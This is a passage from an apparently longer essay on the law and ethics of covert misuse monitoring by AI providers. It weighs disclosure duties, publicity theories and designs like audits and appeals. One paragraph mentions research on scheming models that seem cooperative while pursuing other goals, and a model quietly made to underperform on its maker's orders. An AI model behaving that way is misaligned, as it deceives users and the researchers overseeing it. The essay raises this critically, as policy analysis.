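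The EU's Digital Services Act imposes a broader duty on companies that host users' content, which must promptly tell the authorities if they learn of information suggesting a crime that threatens someone's life or safety. The Act also bans any general obligation to monitor. It was written with social networks and similar services in mind, and it is still disputed whether a private chatbot conversation counts as hosted content.

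If it does count, the Act would also require providers to describe their moderation tools in their terms, including any automated decisions. When they restrict content or suspend an account for breaking the rules, they would have to give the user reasons and mention any automated tools behind the decision. That explanation is much closer to individual notice than anything in the GDPR.

The EU's AI Act requires makers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks, and to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties in August 2026, and the Digital Omnibus delayed other parts of the Act but not these. The rules encourage monitoring, since providers can't report incidents they haven't noticed. But they don't require providers to read conversations, or specify what providers should tell users whose conversations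 they read.

California's frontier-model law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Large developers must publish how they manage catastrophic risks and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. A risk is catastrophic if it could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. One user planning a shooting would usually fall outside the law, and so would most extraction campaigns.

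Canadian privacy law allowed OpenAI to tell the police about the Tumbler Ridge shooter's account in an emergency, but no law required it to. The government introduced Bill C-34 on 10 June 2026 (Ridder, 2026, *AI safety advocates say bill a good ‘first step’ on regulation*). The bill would require chatbot companies to act "responsibly" and adopt crisis protocols for cases of self-harm, suicide or violence, according to *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’* (The Canadian Press, 2026). An advocate quoted in that article thought the bill's effect would depend on details still to come.

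British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, welcomed the bill but said it fell short of what the province wanted (The Canadian Press, *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says*, 2026). In September, after reports that ChatGPT had coached the shooter, she asked for changes to criminal law to hold AI companies accountable (The Canadian Press, *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change*, 2026).

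Prime Minister Mark Carney then said that Parliament would deal with AI safety in the autumn. It was unclear whether he meant Bill C-34 or a separate law (Karadeglija, 2026, *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports*).

Van Dort proposes a general duty to report serious threats to a clearing house like the one for child abuse material, where experts would decide whether to involve the police. This would take borderline decisions away from companies. But a company that faced fines for missing a threat would probably report too many conversations, so the experts would have to read more harmless ones.

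### Disclosing monitoring without disclosing the rule

These laws often require a provider to reveal that it monitors, but seldom to reveal exactly what triggers a flag.

| Law | That monitoring exists, and why | The exact detection rule | That it flagged this user |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Yes, when collecting data | No, but sometimes an explanation of the logic | On request, with exceptions |
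| ePrivacy Directive | Yes, with consent, if it reads the user's device | No | No |
| Digital Services Act, if it covers chatbots | Yes, in the terms of service | No | Yes, with reasons, if it restricts the user |
| California Consumer Privacy Act | Yes, when collecting data | No | On request, with exceptions |
| FTC's ban on deception | If silence would mislead | No | If the provider promised notice, or silence would mislead |
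| SB 53 | Only as part of a general safety plan | No, and companies can black out sensitive details | No |

Article 15 of the GDPR makes it harder to keep a flag secret in Europe, because it lets people ask for a copy of their personal data, including any misuse score attached to their account. A company can withhold some of the data to protect other people's rights, but it can't ignore the request. This right would help dishonest resellers less than honest customers, because someone who opened 1,000 accounts under false names would struggle to prove that the data was theirs.

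People can demand more if a machine alone made a significant decision about them. The company must then give them "meaningful information about the logic involved". In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. The Court of Justice held that the rule entitled her to a clear explanation of how the system had used her data, but not necessarily to the algorithm. The court suggested that telling her how different data would have changed the result might be enough.

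For misuse detection, that kind of explanation could reveal the detection rule. Suppose Heron, the invented translation company, had automatically closed Maria's account after her forty wedding invitations. If it told her that thirty-nine would have been fine, it would reveal its limit, which could then reach fraudsters. It could instead explain that she had sent many nearly identical letters within a short time. That would tell Maria enough to appeal, since she could reply that the letters were invitations.

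The court also ruled that a company claiming an explanation would expose a trade secret must show the disputed information to the regulator or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. If Heron's limit qualified as a trade secret, Heron could keep the number from Maria but not from a regulator investigating her complaint.

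## Does covert monitoring undermine the legitimacy of safety oversight?

A provider has legitimacy, as the term is used here, when people are justified in accepting its power to watch and restrict them. A provider can obey the law and still lack legitimacy. Customers who don't know about a hidden check have not accepted it, even if they are happy to keep using the product. Surveys can measure how many people accept monitoring, but they can't establish whether those people have good reason to.

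The usual argument that covert monitoring weakens safety oversight has five steps:

1. Oversight needs cooperation from users, researchers and governments.
2. They cooperate only if they can check what the provider tells them.
3. Covert monitoring prevents them from checking.
4. Someone usually discovers it.
5. People then doubt the provider's honest claims too, so all of its oversight becomes weaker.

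### How well the argument holds up

A provider can do much of its monitoring alone, such as running a classifier on its own servers or closing an account. But it relies on users to report wrong flags, on outside researchers to report weaknesses, and on the police to follow up threats. Only governments can impose export controls on a company that copies models. Most oversight beyond the provider's own servers therefore depends on the cooperation of others.

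The second step is too strong, because governments sometimes act on claims they can't fully check. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Nathan Lambert writes that Anthropic has not given enough facts about distillation to make its accusations fully believable, but also reports serious discussions in Washington about acting against the Chinese developers.

Philosophers disagree about how much people need to verify. John Rawls thought a society's principles of justice should be public, meaning that everyone should know the principles, know that others know them, and be able to tell what they require and whether others comply. G. A. Cohen objected that good-faith effort can be enough. He gave the example of wartime Britain, where people expected each other to "do their bit" although nobody could say exactly how much that was.

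The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005) suggests a reply to Cohen: verification matters more when the burdens on people are large relative to the benefits. This seems right for monitoring too. A customer whose answer arrives two seconds late can take the provider's word for the reason, but one who loses an account needs a way to check it. Verification also doesn't have to cover every case. People could judge a monitoring system by its overall error rate if they trusted the figure, just as they can see whether a town has a litter problem without following each resident.

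The third step also applies to some disclosed monitoring. Maria, the wedding planner flagged by the fictional translation company Heron, knew that it scanned her texts. She could not have checked its forty-letter limit, but she knew enough to ask about it.

In *Deep Secrecy*, Pozen (2010) uses the sociologist Kim Lane Scheppele's distinction between shallow and deep secrets. If an employee knows that her boss held a meeting about her, but not what the boss said, the secret is shallow. If she doesn't know the meeting took place, it is deep. Information requests and lawsuits rarely expose deep secrets, because someone has to know roughly what to ask for. Covert monitoring is a deep secret, while a secret detection rule is a shallow one if users know they are monitored.

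The fourth step relies on a biased sample, because nobody can count the hidden checks that haven't been discovered. Outsiders found the Claude Code marker, but a check on the provider's own servers might go undetected for years.

Employees can still reveal covert monitoring. Pozen suggests that deep secrets may even encourage leaks, because an insider who objects has few colleagues to argue with and may see no option except going public. Thomas Tamm, a US Justice Department lawyer, told the *New York Times* about a secret surveillance programme, apparently for this reason. Suppose 30 employees know about a hidden check and each has a 1% chance of revealing it in any year. The chance that at least one of them does is 26% in the first year (1 − 0.99<sup>30</sup>) and about 60% over three years. A long-running check that involves many people is therefore likely to be discovered, but a brief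 one with a small team could well stay secret.

### Why doubt spreads to honest claims

Thereallo, who analysed the marker, wrote that hiding it made Anthropic's other privacy claims harder to believe. This reaction can be reasonable as well as angry. Suppose a customer is 80% sure that a company is generally candid, and thinks a candid company has a 5% chance of hiding such a marker and a less candid one has a 50% chance. After discovering the hidden marker, the customer should be only about 29% sure that the company is candid (0.04 ÷ 0.14).

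The customer would have less reason for doubt if the company had announced that it keeps some checks secret. A candid company might then be 40% likely to run a check like this one. With the other numbers unchanged, the customer should still be 76% sure that the company is candid after finding the check.

The dispute over Claude Fable 5 raised doubts about labs' motives as well as privacy. Goldman reports that Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, thought secretly weakening answers greatly strengthened the argument "that AI safety has been hype to justify monopolistic behavior by labs". This is a serious problem for a company that wants governments to act on its warnings.

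But Thereallo's and Ball's reactions don't show how many people changed their minds. Ball was also responding to a restriction on competitors, which might have drawn the same accusation even if Anthropic had made it visible. Anthropic had described the policy in its system card, so the case is better evidence about hidden interventions than about covert monitoring.

Some of the distrust predated the hidden safeguard. Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* is sympathetic to people who consistently dismiss Anthropic's warnings as marketing. It points out that the company called Mythos Preview too dangerous for the public, then released a version with guardrails two months later. People who already held this view may have seen the hidden safeguard as confirmation.

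Lambert's response shows that a critic can accept visible safeguards while objecting to hidden ones. Lambert found the visible limits on cybersecurity and biology frustrating but thought Anthropic was entitled to impose them. The hidden limit, however, made Lambert doubt the company's safety policies as a whole. When Anthropic made that limit visible, Lambert praised the quick change but wrote that it did not fully restore trust.

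Safety researchers have a further reason for concern because many of them study scheming, in which a model appears to cooperate while pursuing a different goal. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* points out that a model looks much the same to the user when its maker has ordered it to quietly underperform. The essay argues that as companies get better at controlling their models, the more important question may be whether the company deserves trust. That question is harder to answer if the company deceives the researchers it asks to help catch deceptive models.

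The argument is therefore plausible, but nobody has measured its last and most important step. It is much more convincing against hidden data collection and secretly weakened answers than against secret thresholds, because people can know that such thresholds exist and still accept them.

### The case for secrecy

People determined to copy a model have more reason than anyone else to read a provider's disclosures. Few chatbot users read privacy policies, but a company that plans to copy Claude can pay someone to read everything Anthropic publishes. Disclosing how monitoring works may therefore help the people it is meant to catch, while most honest users never see the disclosure. Honest users still benefit indirectly when journalists and developers read disclosures on their behalf, as happened within hours of Fable 5's release.

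Secrecy may also spare innocent people, if Anthropic was right that a hidden safeguard can be narrower. Requiring notice to every affected user could then increase the number of users affected.

Honest customers might choose covert monitoring if a company asked them. Pozen accepts a similar argument for governments, that citizens can authorise certain kinds of secret in advance and judge the results later. Heron could ask its customers to choose between many visible errors and a few hidden ones. Many might choose the hidden errors if each meant a short delay, but few would if each meant a week of bad translations. They would also need to believe that there were few hidden errors, which are harder for customers to count than visible ones.

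Banned users have a weaker claim than other customers to know how a provider monitors them. A reseller who opened a thousand accounts with stolen cards has little basis to complain that the provider won't explain how it caught them. Pozen similarly notes that the direct targets of secret state action often have a weaker claim to information than ordinary citizens do. But a provider does not know whether a user is guilty when it first flags their account, so notice is also for people flagged by mistake. And a reseller's fraud does not remove an honest programmer's claim to know what Claude Code reads from their computer.

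The most persuasive defence of covert monitoring is that it can protect people who never agreed to a chatbot's terms. A poisoner's intended victim would want the monitoring to work. If the poisoner escaped detection because a provider had published its exact threshold, the provider's transparency would not satisfy the victim's family. Oversight can also lose legitimacy when it fails, as OpenAI's did after Tumbler Ridge.

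This is a good reason to hide thresholds and to delay telling a suspect during an investigation, but a much weaker reason to hide that monitoring exists, because any careful criminal already assumes it does. A commenter on *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* goes further, comparing silent safeguards to social media companies quietly reducing the reach of someone's posts. The commenter argues that skilled opponents work out what is happening, while the company fools ordinary people.

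### Kant's test and the police raid

Immanuel Kant proposed that a policy affecting other people's rights is wrong if its principle could not be made public. Taken literally, this would rule out too much. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of police who plan to raid a mafia. Publishing the date would ruin the raid, but this doesn't make the raid unjust.

The police could instead publish the more general principle that they sometimes carry out raids without warning. It is hard to decide how general such a principle may be. If Heron announced only that it "protects its service against abuse", the statement would cover the keyboard check, the worse translations and almost anything else.

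The legal philosopher David Luban suggests asking why publicity would defeat a policy. If the policy would fail only because people would resist it for bad reasons, its need for secrecy does not count against it. Fraudsters would use a published threshold to continue their fraud, so Heron can keep its threshold secret. But if Heron announced that it gave flagged customers worse translations, honest customers might leave because they could no longer rely on any translation. That is a good reason to leave, so the need for secrecy counts against the practice.

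### Secrets about secrets

In *Democratic Secrecy* (1999), the political scientist Dennis Thompson defended a more practical condition, which he called second-order publicity about first-order secrecy. A government may keep a particular secret if the decision to keep secrets of that kind is public, so that citizens can argue about it. An AI provider would meet a similar condition by saying that it checks device settings for signs of resale but won't reveal which values it looks for.

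Thompson recognised a limit to this, which Pozen quotes. Some policies "require obscurity", because even a general announcement would make them useless. Pozen accepts that such cases exist but is sceptical of officials who claim to have found one. Their secrecy means nobody else can test whether it is necessary or whether the goal justifies it. The officials also have little basis for guessing what the public would accept.

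Anthropic's experience with Fable 5 supports that last point. The company had decided that a hidden safeguard would be better for customers. After less than two days of public criticism, it called this the wrong tradeoff. Its statement, which Willison reproduced, told users, "You should have visibility into the safeguards we have in place, and why." Asking a few dozen outside researchers before the launch might have led the company to the same conclusion.

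*People's Right to Know and State Secrecy* disputes the defence itself, criticising both the second-order condition and Thompson's other ground for secrecy, that it may be necessary. *Secret Law* (2018) is less critical of secrecy in general. It concludes that some secret government rules are "especially odious" and others "essentially benign", depending on their characteristics.

Pozen measures a secret's depth by how many people know about it, what sorts of people they are, how much they know and when they learn it. By these measures, the marker was a deep secret, because users knew nothing about it for three months and then learned of it from strangers. The Fable 5 safeguard was shallower because Anthropic described it on launch day, though it was deep for customers who read only the announcement.

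The table applies the three theories to the six things a provider can disclose or hide. Rawls, Thompson and Pozen wrote about societies and governments, so the table extends their ideas.

| What the provider hides | Rawls's publicity | Thompson's condition | Depth, in Pozen's terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| That it monitors at all | Fails | Fails | Very deep |
| What data it takes | Fails unless users know the kinds of data | Met if it names the kinds and hides only details | Deep if users would not expect it |
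| For what purpose | Fails | Fails, because users cannot debate an unknown purpose | Deep, even if users can see the data |
| The detection rule | Met if users know what conduct is forbidden | Met if it says that the rule is secret | Shallow |
| The consequences | Fails | Met if it publishes the possible consequences | Deep if users would not expect them |
| That it has flagged this user | Fails if the user can never contest it | Met if it publishes when and why it delays notice | Shallow if users know the policy |

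Rawls's condition makes it important to distinguish the rule users must follow from the rule used to detect violations. Drivers need to know the speed limit but not where the cameras are. Anthropic's ban on using Claude to develop competing products is more like an unclear speed limit. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* calls the consumer version "absurdly broad", and one commenter joked about having used Claude Code to help train an open model. If users can't tell what is forbidden and the detection rule is secret, they can't know whether they will trigger it.

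Thompson's condition is easier to meet, perhaps too easy. If Heron announced, "We may give some flagged users worse translations without telling them," the secrecy would be public. Such an announcement would make the hidden intervention more honest, but it would still be unfair because Maria couldn't tell whether her own translations were affected, and every other customer would have the same worry.

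Comparing companies with governments also has a limit. *Democratic Authority and State Secrecy* addresses the problem using the idea that a decision's authority can be independent of its content. Football players, for example, accept a referee's decisions even when they disagree with them. A provider might want its customers to accept unexplained bans in the same way, but players know the rules, and the league can replace a bad referee. Customers didn't choose who monitors them and can't vote those people out. They can leave, which citizens often can't, but only a few companies offer the most capable models.

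### Designs between secrecy and full disclosure

A provider could publish the categories of data it checks and keep the exact rules secret, as Anthropic could have done with the marker. Customers could then object, but resellers would learn which settings to change. The provider would be tempted to write "technical information" instead of "your time zone". That wording would protect the signal, but customers would learn almost nothing from it. A reasonable test of the notice is whether a customer who read it would be surprised to discover the check.

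Outside auditors bound by confidentiality could examine the secret parts. For example, they could inspect a random sample of hidden interventions and publish only the error rate. If they checked 300 and found no false positives, they could be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the interventions were mistakes. Pozen argues that who knows a secret can matter more than how many people know it, because officials with different duties are more likely to object. An audit team that included a privacy lawyer and a researcher from outside the company would be more useful than a larger team of fraud specialists.

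Auditors add expense and another possible source of leaks, and the public has to trust them too. Confidential oversight can also become a formality. Pozen notes that critics call the American court that reviews secret surveillance requests a "rubber stamp" because it has approved nearly all of them. A high approval rate could also mean that officials submit only sound requests, but outsiders can't tell which explanation is right. They would have the same suspicion, with more reason, about an auditor whom the provider pays and can dismiss.

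Expiry dates would deal with hidden checks that outlive their usefulness. A check might end after 60 days unless a senior employee outside the team renewed it in writing. Once it ended, the provider would have to describe it publicly within a fixed period. An Anthropic engineer said the company launched the marker in March, so under this rule the Claude Code team would have had to justify it by the end of May, and Anthropic would eventually have told customers about it. But renewals can become routine, and even a delayed description teaches opponents how the provider thinks. An expiry date also doesn't help people the check has already harmed.

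Delayed notice would let investigators watch a suspected campaign without keeping the investigation secret forever. A provider could promise to tell users within 90 days that it had investigated them, unless a named executive approved an extension. During that time, it would need to give the same answer to everyone who asked whether they were under investigation. American agencies sometimes refuse to confirm or deny that a document exists, known as a Glomar response. If a provider gave this answer only to people under investigation, it would alert them.

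Late notice does little to help honest users who have already relied on a weakened answer. Providers could therefore delay notice when they only observe users but give it immediately when they change an answer, even if they don't explain what triggered the change. Attackers would learn something from each notice, and providers would probably have to accept more false positives in return, as Anthropic did.

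Appeals give wrongly flagged users a remedy, but they take up reviewers' time. Suppose a provider bans 1,000 accounts, 50 of them by mistake. If 40 of the innocent users and 300 of the guilty ones appeal, and each appeal takes 20 minutes, reviewers will spend about 113 hours to restore at most 40 accounts. That is less than three hours for each innocent user who appeals, which seems worthwhile when someone's work depends on the account. The ten innocent users who don't appeal would remain banned, so a low number of successful appeals doesn't prove that the detector is accurate. Guilty users may also appeal just to learn what the provider knows, so reviewers have to explain the ban well enough for an honest user to respond without revealing the detection rule.

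These designs work best together. An appeal is useless without notice, and an expiry date is easier to enforce if an auditor knows that the check exists. For a small company that can't afford all of them, publishing the categories is the easiest place to start, because it takes only a few sentences and gives up only some of the signal's value.

### Safety and commercial protection

Providers use the same tools to stop a biological attack and to stop a rival from copying their model, but the two purposes do not justify the same secrecy. Rawls held that people who exercise political power should justify it with reasons that everyone could reasonably accept. Even a competitor could reasonably accept secrecy that helps prevent an epidemic. Protecting Anthropic's lead does not meet Rawls's standard, because competitors and customers who want cheaper models have no reason to share that goal.

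A company can still legitimately protect its commercial interests, for example by guarding its trade secrets or by stopping resellers from using stolen cards, which nearly everyone can agree is wrong. But when it secretly reads customers' settings or weakens their answers for commercial reasons, it asks them to sacrifice something for its own benefit. Pozen finds deep secrecy less objectionable in a crisis, when officials have clear authority, a narrow and uncontroversial aim, and reason to fear that disclosure would cause severe harm, and when they admit what they did soon afterwards. An investigation into a planned biological attack could meet all of these conditions, but a standing check for resellers probably wouldn't meet most of them.

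Many measures serve both safety and commercial purposes, and a company's profit from a safeguard doesn't prove that its safety reasons are false. Anthropic gave a safety reason for limiting help with frontier AI development, but the limit also hindered its competitors. One way to judge such a measure is to ask whether the company accepts a comparable limit on itself. Anthropic did not, as Jeremy Howard complained.

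With Fable 5, Anthropic originally did the opposite of what this reasoning supports. It told users when a safeguard acted on a request about biology or cybersecurity, where a mistake could kill people, but not when one acted on a request about AI research, where the safeguard also protected Anthropic's market position. Lambert asked why AI research did not get a visible classifier like the others, and thought the difference made the measure look far more like competition than safety.

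Providers could reduce this suspicion by stating the purpose of each kind of check separately and reserving the longest delays and most closely guarded rules for threats to life. Model extraction would remain a difficult case, because Anthropic argues that copied models may lack its safeguards. Anthropic could show an auditor evidence of that danger. Without such evidence, it could easily justify a secret threshold as a measure against extraction, but not covert data collection.
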